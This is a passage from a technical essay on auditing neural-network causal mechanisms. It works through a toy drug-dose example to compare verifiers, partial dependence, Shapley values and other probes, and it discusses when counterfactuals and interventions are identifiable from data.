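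However, these constructions need many inputs, because each true-or-false value in the puzzle requires its own. A mechanism with two parents is much easier to check. If the response network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of age and dose, and 128 lines divide a plane into at most 8,257 regions. Within each region, the network is a linear function of age and dose. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes an algorithm that goes from region to region and checks the sign of the relevant coefficient. If the signs agree everywhere, the network is monotonic. If they don't, the auditor learns where monotonicity fails. For a network that had learned the split mechanism, the dose coefficient would be negative in regions above the age of 65.

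Extra layers make a network harder to check. According to *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), a naive check of a network with three hidden layers of 20 units needs more than 800 yes-or-no variables. But verifiers have improved a lot. Katz and colleagues tested theirs on 45 networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Proving one property took about 110 hours in total for 41 of the networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field's annual competition still uses these networks as a benchmark, now with a time limit of 116 seconds per property. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on a network's output over a region of inputs, and splits the region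 when the limits are too loose to show whether the property holds. It reached 2,575 verdicts in the main track without a recorded error. Three of the other six tools gave a total of 62 wrong or unsupported verdicts, 55 of them from a tool that relies on sampling.

Two of the competition's benchmarks include monotonicity, one for networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. A mechanism for tabular data with a few parents is often no larger than the collision-avoidance networks, so I don't expect the theoretical computational complexity to stop an auditor.

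The more serious limits are that somebody has to think of a property before a verifier can check it, and that a proof covers only the network. If the split mechanism is the true one but the network has learned the uniform one, a verifier will correctly prove that the network never predicts harm from a larger dose, even though a larger dose would leave three in ten patients worse off.

Some designs are also harder to verify than a regression network. For example, a verifier would have to treat a diffusion mechanism's whole chain of passes as one very deep network.

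### Derivatives

Most audits rely on cheaper probes, which summarise the function without proving anything about it. Suppose from here on that the network has learned the split mechanism exactly. (For the uniform mechanism, all of the probes below put the effect of a unit of dose at 1.1.)

The derivative of $m$ with respect to dose is the rate at which the predicted score changes as the dose rises, with age held constant. Software for training networks computes it automatically. Here it is +2 for every patient under 65 and −1 for everyone else. An auditor with thousands of patients will want a single number, and Waxman and colleagues use the root mean square over the $N$ records:

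$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial m}{\partial\,\text{dose}}(\text{age}_i, \text{dose}_i)\right)^2}$$

For the drug, this comes to √(0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) = √3.1, or about 1.76. Unlike a weight, this number is interpretable, because it is measured in points of response per unit of dose. But squaring removes the sign, so a drug that harmed the young and helped the old by the same amounts would also score 1.76.

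The plain average keeps the sign, but opposite effects cancel, which gives 1.1. Computing both averages helps because they agree in size only when the derivative is the same for everybody. An auditor can therefore infer from the gap between 1.1 and 1.76 that the effect varies, but not for whom. Effects can also change sign in real data. In a model of protein signalling, Asanuma found that the fitted effect of one protein on another ran from about −5.4 at low levels to +2.3 at high ones.

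Derivatives can also mislead when a mechanism jumps or an input has gaps. The split mechanism drops at age 65, by 5 points for patients on 1 unit and by 8 points for patients on 2 units, but is flat in age everywhere else. Its derivative with respect to age is therefore zero for practically every patient in the records, as if age had no influence. Doctors prescribe only 1 or 2 units, so a network's slope in dose at 1 unit depends on how it happens to fill the gap between them. Waxman and colleagues exclude discrete variables from their method for this reason. The difference $m(\text{age}, 2) - m(\text{age}, 1)$ is safer because it uses only doses that patients took.

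### Partial dependence and individual curves

A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one parent changes. To find its height at dose $d$, the auditor sets everyone's dose to $d$, leaves their ages alone, and averages the network's outputs:

$$\mathrm{PD}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(\text{age}_i, d)$$

This gives averages of 10.5 at 1 unit and 11.6 at 2 for both the split and uniform mechanisms, so their plots are the same straight line with a slope of 1.1 and don't show the harm to older patients.

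The same weakness matters in clinics. *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT) treatment recommendation and outcome prediction*, which concerns surgery for people with walking disorders, gives the example of a stiff ankle as a reason to lengthen the calf muscle. The strength of that reason may depend on the patient's age, which a partial dependence plot would not show.

The plot can still give the correct average effect of an intervention. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that its formula is the same as the one for computing do(dose = $d$) by averaging over the age distribution of all patients. For the two to match, the model must predict well, and the graph must meet two conditions. None of the other inputs may be an effect of the plotted variable, and together they must block every back-door path, which is a path to the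 response that starts with an arrow into the plotted variable, such as the path from dose back to age and on to response. Dose meets both graph conditions if causal sufficiency holds.

Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of black-box model to predict house prices in 506 areas around Boston, then plotted how the predictions depend on nitric oxide pollution. They assumed that pollution affects none of the other predictors. The plots suggested that prices hardly respond to nitric oxide until its concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then fall. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the fall is causal or comes from something missing in the data. The plots cannot settle this, because their causal interpretation depends on the assumed causal graph.

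Age does not meet the conditions, because it affects dose. A partial dependence plot for age holds everyone's dose fixed, so it shows only age's direct influence, which *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) identifies as the natural direct effect. Under the uniform mechanism, moving everyone from the younger group to the older one lowers the plot by 2 points. But doctors would also prescribe less to older patients, which lowers their outcomes by a further 0.66 points on average, so the total effect is −2.66. An auditor can get the total effect by intervening on age in the whole causal generative model and letting the dose mechanism respond.

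To plot individual conditional expectation curves, the auditor draws $m(\text{age}_i, d)$ against $d$ separately for each patient. *E-CatBoost*, a study of deaths in intensive care, explains that the partial dependence plot is the average of these curves. For the drug, 70% of the curves rise by 2 points per unit and 30% fall by 1 point per unit. Colouring the curves by age shows which patients are at risk.

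In an additive noise model, adding a patient's noise value to one of these curves gives that patient's counterfactual score at each dose. In a flow, the noise can change the curve's shape as well as its height, so the auditor has to infer each patient's noise before drawing any curves.

### Correlated parents and accumulated local effects

Partial dependence plots and individual curves both combine values that may never occur together. Suppose the response had a third parent, kidney function, which declines with age. To plot the response at age 90, the auditor would set every patient's age to 90 and leave their kidney function unchanged, so many of the points behind the curve would combine an age of 90 with the kidney function of a 30-year-old. The training data contain no such patients, so the network's output for them may be almost anything, even though the curve looks as smooth there as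 elsewhere.

Accumulated local effects avoid most of these combinations. At each dose, the auditor averages the derivative over only those patients who received about that dose, and then adds up the averages from the lowest dose $d_0$ to $d$:

$$\mathrm{ALE}(d) = \int_{d_0}^{d} E\!\left[\frac{\partial m}{\partial\,\text{dose}} \;\Big|\; \text{dose} = z\right] dz$$

The drawback is that the curve now depends on who gets which dose. If doses varied continuously, with the same age mix near 1 unit and near 2 units as in the hospital's records, only 37% of patients near 1 unit would be under 65, and the slope there would be 0.37 × 2 − 0.63 × 1, or about 0.1. Near 2 units, 90% would be under 65, and the slope would be about 1.7. The curve would be almost flat at first and then steep, which a pharmacologist could easily mistake for a threshold dose below which the drug does little. But each patient's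 own response is a straight line, and the curve bends only because doctors tend to give younger patients higher doses.

### Shapley values and surrogate models

Shapley values divide one patient's prediction among the parents. They rely on a quantity $v(S)$, the average output when the parents in the set $S$ have this patient's values and the others have values drawn from the records. (Some versions draw the other values only from similar patients, which changes the results.) The Shapley value of a parent is the average change in $v$ when that parent joins the set, over all the orders in which the parents could join. With two parents there are two orders, so

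$$\phi_{\text{dose}} = \tfrac12\big[v(\text{dose}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\text{age}, \text{dose}) - v(\text{age})\big]$$

For a 70-year-old on 2 units, the network predicts 6, against an average of 11.56 for all patients. The Shapley formula attributes −5.39 of the difference to age and −0.17 to dose. If the same patient takes 1 unit, the prediction is 7 and the dose's share is −0.22. Raising the dose from 1 unit to 2 therefore lowers the patient's predicted score by 1 point but raises the dose's Shapley value by 0.05. That increase is the average of the dose's effect across all patients (+1.1) and its effect at this patient's age (−1), which nearly cancel. The harm appears under age instead. The Shapley values divide the prediction correctly, but they do not show what a different dose would do.

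A surrogate is a simple model that approximates the network. The auditor runs the network on many patients and fits, say, a linear equation to its outputs. For the drug, an equation with one term for being 65 or over and one for dose gives the same misleading dose effect of 1.1 as when the analyst fitted it to the records. It still accounts for 97% of the variation in the network's outputs, because it captures the differences between the age groups, which make up most of that variation. A small decision tree that splits first on whether the patient is under 65 and then on dose would reproduce the network perfectly on the recorded doses. A surrogate can therefore fail because of the form the auditor chose for it, even when the network is right.

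Local surrogates, such as LIME, approximate the network only near one patient. This helps if the neighbourhood is small enough. Around a 70-year-old, a linear surrogate fitted to ages 66 to 74 gives the correct dose effect of −1. If the ages are instead spread evenly from 60 to 80, a quarter of the points fall below 65, where the effect is +2, and the estimate shrinks to 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25.

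### The number of parents

The drug response has only two parents, so its auditor does not really need any of these summaries. A mechanism with one parent can be plotted as a curve, and one with two parents as a surface in a single coloured chart. The reversal at 65 would be obvious in that chart. A mechanism with three parents takes a row of such charts. With six parents, ten values of each make a million combinations. A computer can evaluate them in moments, but nobody can look at them all, and ten values of age are too few to locate a jump to the nearest year. If the noise can interact with the parents, as it can in a flow, it counts as one more input.

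Averages help somewhat when the parents do not interact. Almodóvar and colleagues used partial dependence plots for a mechanism that gives the probability of cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart, from four parents: age, body mass index, blood pressure and diabetes. The mechanism adds up a separate contribution from each parent and converts the total into a probability, so plots of the four contributions describe it fully. Almodóvar and colleagues could read from the plots, for instance, that lowering systolic pressure from 180 to 120 cuts the odds of ischaemia by about 45%. They acknowledge that inspection gets harder as graphs grow and mechanisms become more complex.

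Interactions among several parents are much easier to miss. Suppose a drug raises the response by 2 points per unit in most patients, but lowers it by 1 point per unit in those who are 65 or over, have kidney disease and take a certain second medicine. If these traits are independent and occur in 30%, 20% and 10% of patients, the drug harms 6 patients in 1,000. The partial dependence plot has a slope of 1.98, so it doesn't reveal the harm. Splitting the patients by one trait at a time doesn't reveal it either, because the average effect is still 1.94 in older patients, 1.91 in those with kidney disease and 1.82 in those on the second medicine.

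To find such a group, an auditor can compute the dose effect for each patient in the records instead of averaging, pick out the patients for whom it is negative, and see what they have in common. This takes a few lines of code for any number of parents, but it finds only combinations of parent values that appear in the records. A verifier also covers combinations that do not appear there. Its counterexample may therefore be a patient who could not exist, such as a 90-year-old with the kidneys of a 30-year-old, unless the auditor rules out such combinations beforehand.

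## What the data leave undetermined

Plots, derivatives and verifiers describe the function a network has learned, but they do not show whether other functions would have fitted the same records equally well. Usually many would, even with unlimited data, a correct graph and perfect training. Some of these alternatives are the same mechanism in different notation, and an auditor can ignore them. Others match the learned mechanism on every observation and every intervention but give a different answer about what would have happened to a particular patient. Still others disagree about interventions, because an intervention can produce combinations of parent values that appear in no record.

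### The scale of the noise

Suppose a variable equals its parent plus noise, $Y = X + U$, where $U$ follows a standard bell curve. Let $\Phi(u)$ be the proportion of the bell curve that lies below $u$. Then $V = \Phi(U)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the same mechanism becomes

$$Y = X + \Phi^{-1}(V)$$

The two formulas give the same answers, although the first is a straight line in its noise and the second is a curve that steepens as its noise approaches 0 or 1. If $X$ was 2 and $Y$ was 3, the first formula gives $U = 1$ and the second gives $V = 0.84$. Had $X$ been 5, $Y$ would have been 6 under both.

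This works for any invertible function $g$. The new mechanism converts the noise back before doing anything else:

$$\tilde u = g(u), \qquad \tilde f(\mathrm{pa}, \tilde u) = f\big(\mathrm{pa},\, g^{-1}(\tilde u)\big)$$

Nobody observes the noise, so its units are arbitrary. Sick and Dürr point out that the form of every mechanism depends on the noise distribution the analyst assumes. They chose the logistic distribution for all their experiments because it makes the coefficients log odds ratios. A sufficiently flexible model fits the data equally well with another distribution.

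In an additive noise model, the only arbitrary choice is a constant. For example, adding 3 to the network's predictions and subtracting 3 from everyone's noise leaves the outcomes unchanged. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on fast counterfactual prediction, proves that additive mechanisms that fit the same data differ only by such constants at the parent values that occur, and that the constants cancel in a counterfactual.

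An audit may therefore find that one model gives a patient a noise value of 2 and another gives 0.98, and neither is more correct. A formula for a mechanism also means little without its noise distribution. For instance, $Y = e^{X+U}$ and $Y = e^X W$ are the same mechanism if $W = e^U$, so arguing about whether the noise adds or multiplies is pointless.

All this holds only if $g$ is the same for every combination of parent values. If $g$ changes with the parents, the new mechanism can still fit the data perfectly, but its counterfactuals differ.

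### Agreement on everything except the individual

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, give a small example. A coin toss decides whether $T$ is 0 or 1, and the noise $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. When $T = 1$, both of the following models set $Y = U$. They differ when $T = 0$:

- In the first model, $Y = U - 1$.
- In the second model, $Y = -U$.

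Both expressions are uniform between −1 and 0, so the two models generate exactly the same data. Intervening to set $T$ to 0 or 1 for everyone also produces the same distributions in both models. But in a case where $T$ was 0 and $Y$ was −0.3, the first model implies $U = 0.7$, so $Y$ would have been 0.7 with $T = 1$. The second implies $U = 0.3$, so $Y$ would have been 0.3.

If $T$ is a treatment, everyone in the first model gains exactly 1 from it. In the second model the gain is $2U$, which ranges from 0 to 2 and averages 1. Converting the first model's noise into the second's means keeping $U$ when $T = 1$ and replacing it with $1 - U$ when $T = 0$. This conversion depends on the parent, $T$, so the models differ in what they imply about the world.

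The same thing can happen with the drug. In the location-scale version of the split mechanism, older patients on 2 units score $6 + 1.5u$. The 70-year-old with $u = 2$, who scored 9 on 1 unit, would therefore also have scored 9 on 2 units. But if the noise follows a bell curve, a mechanism that returns $6 - 1.5u$ on 2 units fits the records just as well, because a bell curve is symmetric. Under that mechanism, this patient would have scored 3 on 2 units.

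The choice of mechanism can also affect answers to questions about a population. The first mechanism implies that the larger dose lowers the score of about 98% of older patients, while the second implies about 66%. No randomised trial, however large, can decide between these figures, because it measures each person's score on only one dose.

In *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, De Lara (2025) works through a similar case with a continuous dose. Patients in an imaginary randomised trial receive between 0 and 10 units. Their average health outcome rises from 7.8 at 4 units to 9.7 at 6, with a standard deviation of 1 at each dose. Alice received 4 units and had an outcome of 5. The question is what her outcome would have been if she had received 6.

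- If the noise simply adds to the average, her outcome would have been 6.9.
- If the noise changes sign at a dose of 5, her outcome would have been 12.6.
- A third model gives each patient a smooth random curve of outcomes, with a correlation of about 0.6 between the outcomes at 4 units and at 6. It puts her outcome at around 8.0, give or take 0.8.

All three models fit the trial exactly. De Lara observes that an additive noise model assumes that patients keep their rank when the dose changes, though it looks like a modest assumption about errors. He regards this as a choice that no data can refute, and proposes models that state it separately, so that an analyst can change it without changing the interventional predictions. In 2000, the statistician Philip Dawid had gone further, calling such counterfactuals "metaphysical" and recommending that causal analysis stop at interventions. De Lara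 disagrees with that recommendation because concepts such as harm and fairness to an individual rely on counterfactuals.

The rank assumption is easier to defend if the noise mostly reflects general health, since patients who do well on one dose will then probably do well on another. But if the noise reflects how fast the body breaks down the drug, the patients who do best on a small dose may be the slow metabolisers, who would do worst on a large one. The closest thing to direct evidence is a crossover trial, in which each patient takes both doses at different times, but it settles the question only if the patient's noise is the same in both periods.

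### Mechanisms that keep everyone's rank

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that the data determine the counterfactuals when a variable and its noise term are both single numbers and two conditions hold. The noise must be independent of the parents, as causal sufficiency implies, and the mechanism must either rise with the noise at every combination of parent values or fall with it at every combination. All models that satisfy these conditions and fit the data then give the same counterfactuals.

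The reason is that ranks are visible even though noise is not. Suppose the mechanism rises with the noise. Among patients with the same parent values, the one with the higher noise then has the higher outcome, so a patient's rank in outcome is also their rank in noise. Because the noise is independent of the parents, that rank stays the same when the parents change. The counterfactual outcome is therefore the value at the same rank among cases with the new parents:

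$$y' = F_{\mathrm{pa}'}^{-1}\big(F_{\mathrm{pa}}(y)\big)$$

Here $F_{\mathrm{pa}}(y)$ is the proportion of cases with parents $\mathrm{pa}$ whose outcome is at most $y$. Both parts of the formula come from the data, and it uses neither the mechanism nor the noise distribution. In the coin-toss example, −0.3 exceeds 70% of the outcomes with $T = 0$, and the matching value for $T = 1$ is 0.7. A mechanism that always decreases with the noise reverses the ranks twice and gives the same answer. The theorem does not cover the model with $-U$, which increases with the noise for one value of $T$ and decreases for the other.

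Lu and colleagues proved an earlier version of the theorem in 2020. It covers additive noise models, location-scale models and one-dimensional flows, all of which are monotone in the noise by construction. Because of this, a well-trained flow will return 0.7 even if $-U$ is the truth. A second flow trained from a different starting point will also return 0.7, so auditors can't treat the agreement as evidence that 0.7 is right.

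Javaloy and colleagues prove a version for causal normalizing flows, which model all the variables together. If two such models have the same data distribution, they differ only by a separate invertible transformation of each variable's noise, the harmless convention described above. To show that flows can represent a broad class of systems, Javaloy and colleagues also replace each mechanism of an arbitrary structural causal model with an increasing one, the conditional quantile function. This preserves the distribution of the data but not always the counterfactuals. In the second coin-toss model, it changes $-U$ to $U - 1$.

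Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, name the property that all these proofs establish. Two models are exogenously isomorphic if they share a causal order and one can convert each noise term of the first into the matching noise term of the second, using an invertible function that does not depend on the parents. The conversion must also carry one noise distribution to the other and leave every mechanism's output the same. Models related in this way agree on every counterfactual question, including questions that combine several interventions. Chen and Du then show that fitting the data is enough to guarantee the property, given four conditions:

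- The causal order is known.
- The noise terms are independent of one another.
- Each mechanism is monotone in its noise, in a direction that does not change with the parents.
- The data have a strictly positive density, so every combination of values can occur.

Monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary. Contact between physical objects can violate it, since the same small nudge may push an object one way or the other depending on the angle. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, therefore allow the direction of monotonicity to change with the parents. They still require each mechanism to be invertible once the parents are fixed, and they add that the function converting one model's noise into another's must not depend on the parents, for any two models that fit the data. Invertibility alone is not enough. With bell-curve noise centered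 at zero, $Y = \mathrm{sgn}(X)\,U$ fits the same data as $Y = U$, where $\mathrm{sgn}(X)$ is 1 for positive $X$ and −1 for negative $X$. If $X$ was 1, the two models disagree about the sign $Y$ would have had with $X = -1$.

The added condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and an auditor has no direct way to check it. Tan and colleagues built a working model from the idea, in which a learned switch chooses the direction for each combination of parent values. In simulations where the direction flips at a threshold, its mean squared counterfactual error was 0.16, compared with 0.73 for an additive noise model and for two other baselines. Presumably the data sometimes contain evidence of the flip, as when skewed noise makes the distribution of outcomes turn into its mirror image. In the $\mathrm{sgn}(X)$ example the noise is symmetric, so the data contain no such evidence. On a simulated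 pushing task where reversals were much weaker, a plain linear model had a lower error than theirs.

There is also an argument for monotonicity that a domain expert can assess. Suppose that each patient's response varies continuously with the dose, and that at any given dose different noise values give different responses. Then no two patients can swap ranks, because their response curves would have to cross, and at the crossing two noise values would give the same response. De Lara's second model avoids such a crossing only because almost every patient's curve jumps at a dose of 5, which few pharmacologists would accept. In the third model the curves cross smoothly. Its noise is a random curve for each patient instead of a single number, so two patients can have the same outcome at one dose and different outcomes at another.

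Hidden common causes also make counterfactuals harder to recover, because they make the noise depend on the parents. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that counterfactuals can still be recovered if there is an instrumental variable, which is independent of the noise and affects the outcome only through the parent. If the parent takes a finite number of values, the instrument must take at least as many and influence the parent strongly.

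These theorems also assume that the model matches the data distribution exactly, which a trained network may not do. In a benchmark by Sick and Dürr, a causal normalizing flow did not reproduce the two peaks in one variable's distribution, and its interventional predictions for another variable were also inaccurate.

### Noise with several dimensions

The rank argument breaks down when the noise consists of more than one number, because points in a plane have no natural order. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman turn this into an impossibility result. Suppose the noise is a pair $(u_1, u_2)$ drawn independently from a standard bell curve. Rotating the pair leaves its distribution unchanged. A second mechanism that rotates the noise at some parent values, and then applies the true mechanism, therefore produces the same distribution of outcomes at every parent value. But the two mechanisms generally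 give different counterfactuals when the parents change from a value without rotation to one with it.

This can happen even when the outcome is a single score. Suppose a patient's score is the average for their age and dose plus $u_1$, and $u_2$ plays no part. Rotating $(u_1, u_2)$ by a quarter turn at the larger dose makes the score there depend on $u_2$ instead. Under the first mechanism, a patient's deviation from the average stays the same when the dose changes, while under the second, their deviation at the old dose gives no information about their deviation at the new one. Both mechanisms fit all records and all trials. Variational autoencoders and adversarial generators often use noise with many dimensions, so a good fit doesn't show that their predictions for individuals are correct unless something else restricts the mechanism. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman also propose estimating how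 large the disagreement can get by training a second model to fit the data equally well while differing from the first as much as possible.

For outcomes that themselves have several dimensions, such as images, De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, supply a restriction. Of all the ways to turn the noise distribution into the outcome distribution, they choose the one that moves points the least, measured by average squared distance. Under standard conditions there is exactly one such map, and it is the gradient of a convex function, which rules out the rotations. It also generalises the idea of rising with the noise:

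$$\big\langle f(\mathrm{pa}, u_1) - f(\mathrm{pa}, u_2),\; u_1 - u_2 \big\rangle \ge 0$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are two noise vectors. The inequality requires the outcome to move broadly in the same direction as the noise.

They tested the method on a problem with a known answer. Each case is a point on an ellipse, the noise is the ellipse's two half-widths, and the parent is the angle. The counterfactual question is where the point would have been at other angles, so a correct model traces the whole ellipse. An earlier flow by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues had an average error of 607% when the angle was independent of the noise. The new flows reached 0.76%, or 2.3% without the least-movement rule.

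The true counterfactuals for chest X-rays are unknown. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report better scores on several consistency checks for these images, but warn that such checks do not show that the counterfactuals are valid. Uniqueness comes from the rule they chose, and the real process need not follow that rule. They also note that in several dimensions the choice of noise distribution can affect the counterfactuals. Their theorem fixes this distribution as uniform.

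### Outcomes that fall into categories

Data often record a continuous quantity as a category. Sick and Dürr give the example of school grades for a 100-metre run. Everyone who finishes within a given range of times gets the same grade, so the grade only narrows the noise down to an interval. Under a different training plan, a boundary between grades might fall inside that interval, and then some noise values in it would lead to one grade and some to another.

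Suppose the hospital had recorded only whether patients recovered, and that 60% of older patients recover on 1 unit and 40% on 2 units. The proportion who would recover whichever dose they received could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. Dividing this range by 60% gives a probability between 0 and two thirds that an older patient who recovered on 1 unit would also have recovered on 2. For an older patient who did not recover on 1 unit, the data allow any probability from 0 to 1.

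Rank preservation helps here too, but less than it does for continuous outcomes. If a single noise term ranks patients by how readily they recover, the top 60% recover on 1 unit and the top 40% on 2. The first patient, who recovered on 1 unit, would then have recovered on 2 with probability exactly two thirds, so that outcome is still uncertain. The second patient, who did not recover on 1 unit, would certainly not have recovered on 2.

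Bounds can be narrow enough to be useful. If 95% of patients recover on one dose and 90% on the other, the chance that a patient who recovered on the first would have recovered on the second is between 89% and 95%. For larger models with discrete variables, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman cite Zhang and colleagues, who compute such bounds by polynomial programming.

A model that returns one definite counterfactual for a categorical variable adds something that the data did not contain. For example, Javaloy and colleagues fit flows to discrete variables by adding a random fraction between 0 and 1 to each recorded integer. This lets the flow run backwards, but the noise it recovers depends partly on that fraction.

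### Parent values that never occur

In the hospital's records, a fifth of older patients received 2 units. At a second, hypothetical hospital, doctors never give 2 units to patients aged 65 or over. Its younger patients score an average of 12 on 1 unit and 14 on 2 units, and its older patients score an average of 7 on 1 unit. Predicting the average under do(dose = 2) requires the average score of older patients on 2 units, but this hospital has no such patients.

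If the split mechanism holds, that score is 6 and the overall average is 11.6. If the second unit helps older patients by 1 point, the score is 8 and the average is 12.2. A model without interactions would apply the younger patients' gain of 2 points to older patients, giving a score of 9 and an average of 12.5. A neural network will also return a number, which depends on its architecture and random starting weights. Here the data leave the interventional answer itself undetermined, even with the correct graph and no hidden common causes.

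Testing the model on held-out records does not reveal the problem, because those records have the same gap. This is an example of underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues' term for when many models fit the data and agree on held-out cases but rely on different mechanisms.

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove a lower limit on the resulting error. They start with binary variables, so each mechanism is a table with one cell for each combination of parent values. Without noise, each record fills in the cells that match its parent values. If $m$ cells remain empty, then $2^m$ models fit the data perfectly. Cells for rare combinations will fill as data accumulate, but cells for combinations that never occur will stay empty.

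Let $R(P, P')$ be the proportion of permitted interventions on which two models $P$ and $P'$ give different results. The theorem, which they call the observational floor, is

$$\sup_{P^\star} E\big[R(\hat P, P^\star)\big] \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{P,\,P'} R(P, P')$$

where $\hat P$ is the model that a learning method chooses, and $P^\star$, $P$ and $P'$ range over all the models that fit the data perfectly. Suppose two of these models disagree on 40% of interventions. Whatever model the method chooses, it must differ from at least one of the two on at least 20% of interventions. The method has no information about which of them is true, so in the worst case its error is at least 20%. For combinations that never occur, more records of the same kind do not lower this figure.

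The floor is a worst case over the models that remain possible, so an assumption that rules out some of them lowers it. If the second hospital assumed that age and dose do not interact, it could predict 12.5 with confidence, though the prediction would be only as reliable as that assumption.

Correlated parents cause a milder version of the same problem. If kidney function is almost perfectly correlated with age, declining as patients get older, the records cannot show which of the two changes the response to the drug. A model that attributes the whole effect to age and one that attributes it all to kidney function will fit the records equally well, but they will make different predictions about a treatment that improves kidney function.

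### Choosing interventions that separate the candidates

Experiments can fill such gaps. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a method for choosing which experiments to run, called interventional separation selection.

1. Collect every candidate model that is compatible with the records.
2. Among the permitted interventions up to a cost limit, find one on which two candidates predict different results. By default, take the cheapest.
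3. Carry it out on the real system and discard the candidates whose predictions were wrong.
4. Repeat until no permitted intervention within the limit separates the candidates that remain.

If the true system was among the candidates, every surviving model now correctly predicts the result of every permitted intervention within the limit, including those that nobody ran. More than one model may survive, but they all make the same predictions for these interventions. The stopping rule compares the surviving models only with one another, so the auditor can check it without knowing the true system. Finding the cheapest separating intervention is NP-complete in general, but it is tractable if each intervention changes only a few variables.

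Khanzadeh and colleagues tried the method on image classifiers, using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image shows three coloured digits. The first is a pointer, which selects the left of the other two if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In the training images, large digits are close to red and small ones close to green, so a network can get every label right by using either the shapes or the colours.

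Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out ones. The researchers then edited single digits, either recolouring them or swapping large digits for small ones and vice versa. On 26% of the edits, the networks disagreed with the label that the shapes imply. A rule based purely on colour would disagree equally often, and the networks had learned to read colour. When one training digit in ten was given a random colour, so that the training data included some mismatches between colour and shape, the disagreement fell to 3%.

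The certification test used different networks, which the researchers built so that each digit's contribution passes through a single internal unit. The candidates were rules for how that unit might depend on shape and colour. For 15 of these networks, certifying the behaviour on one image took 13.6 interventions on average, with a tolerance of 0.05 in the output probability and a limit on how far the colours could change. Random probing with the same stopping rule needed about eight times as many. The true rule was among the candidates for 96% of the images, and every certificate issued for those images was correct.

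When none of the candidates was correct, the method gave no warning. Three further networks bypassed the unit that all the candidates relied on. For interventions that set this unit directly, 97% of runs at the wider of two cost limits ended with an invalid certificate because the candidates agreed on a wrong answer. Twenty randomly chosen extra interventions exposed 69% of these invalid certificates. An auditor using the method should therefore reserve part of the budget for random checks.

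The experiment concerns classifiers. Its method does not carry over directly to a causal generative model of patients, because each query reruns the same case with its noise unchanged, which is possible with a network but not with a patient.

The idea still helps with deciding which trial to run. The second hospital could train several models on its records and look for the interventions on which they disagree most. If the models disagree most about older patients on 2 units, a small, carefully monitored trial in that group would be more informative than thousands of additional records from the same doctors.

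The table groups the features of a learned response mechanism by what supports them, assuming the graph is correct and there are no hidden common causes.

| Feature of the learned function | Status | Evidence that would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Average and spread of scores at common combinations of age and dose | Fact, up to sampling error | The existing records; a randomised trial would also test for hidden common causes |
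| The same at rare combinations | Fact in principle, uncertain in practice | More records, or a study of those patients |
| Units and distribution of a single noise term | Convention | None needed; the builder should state the choice |
| A constant moved between the function and the noise | Convention | None needed; setting the average noise to zero removes it |
| A particular patient's score on another dose | Follows from the data only with an assumption such as rank preservation | Subject knowledge, or a crossover trial if the patient's noise is stable |
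| Whether a particular patient would have recovered on another dose | Bounds, or a probability if ranks are preserved | A finer measurement of the outcome, plus the evidence in the row above |
| Scores at combinations that doctors never prescribe | Extrapolation | An experiment that creates the combination |
| Scores at doses beyond the recorded range | Extrapolation | A trial at those doses, or established pharmacology |
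| Scores for patients who could not exist | Extrapolation with no practical meaning | None; the auditor should exclude them |

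## Mechanisms built as sums of readable effects

A mechanism is easier to audit if its builder restricts the network, before training, to adding up one contribution from each parent. An auditor can then plot each contribution as a curve or read it as a coefficient, and together these describe the whole mechanism. The restriction also fills some of the gaps in the data, because it excludes every mechanism in which one parent changes the effect of another. If the parents do interact in this way, what it fills in will be misleading rather than helpful.

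### Additive noise and additive parents

A function is additive in the parents if it has the form

$$m(\mathrm{pa}) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

A mechanism that is additive in the parents differs from an additive noise model, which lets $m$ be any function of the parents. The split mechanism for the drug has additive noise but isn't additive in the parents, since a unit of dose adds 2 points at age 40 and subtracts 1 point at age 70.

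An auditor can check a trained network for additivity by swapping values between patients (Di Cecco, 2026, *The Quadrilateral Loss*). For a 40-year-old on 1 unit and a 70-year-old on 2 units, the split mechanism predicts 12 and 6, for a sum of 18. If the two patients swap doses, it predicts 14 and 7, for a sum of 21. The sums differ by 3 points, which is the gap between the two dose effects. Under the uniform mechanism, both sums are 21.3. Di Cecco proves that, if every combination of parent values is allowed, a function is additive exactly when the sums match for every pair of patients and every parent. The check also works on ReLU networks, where the usual derivative test for interactions returns zero almost everywhere.

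Now suppose the split mechanism is true, doctors choose doses without regard to age, and an analyst fits an additive model to the records. When the parents are independent, the best-fitting curve for dose is the average response at each dose, up to a constant:

$$E[\text{response} \mid \text{dose}=d] = 0.7(10+2d) + 0.3(8-d) = 9.4 + 1.1d$$

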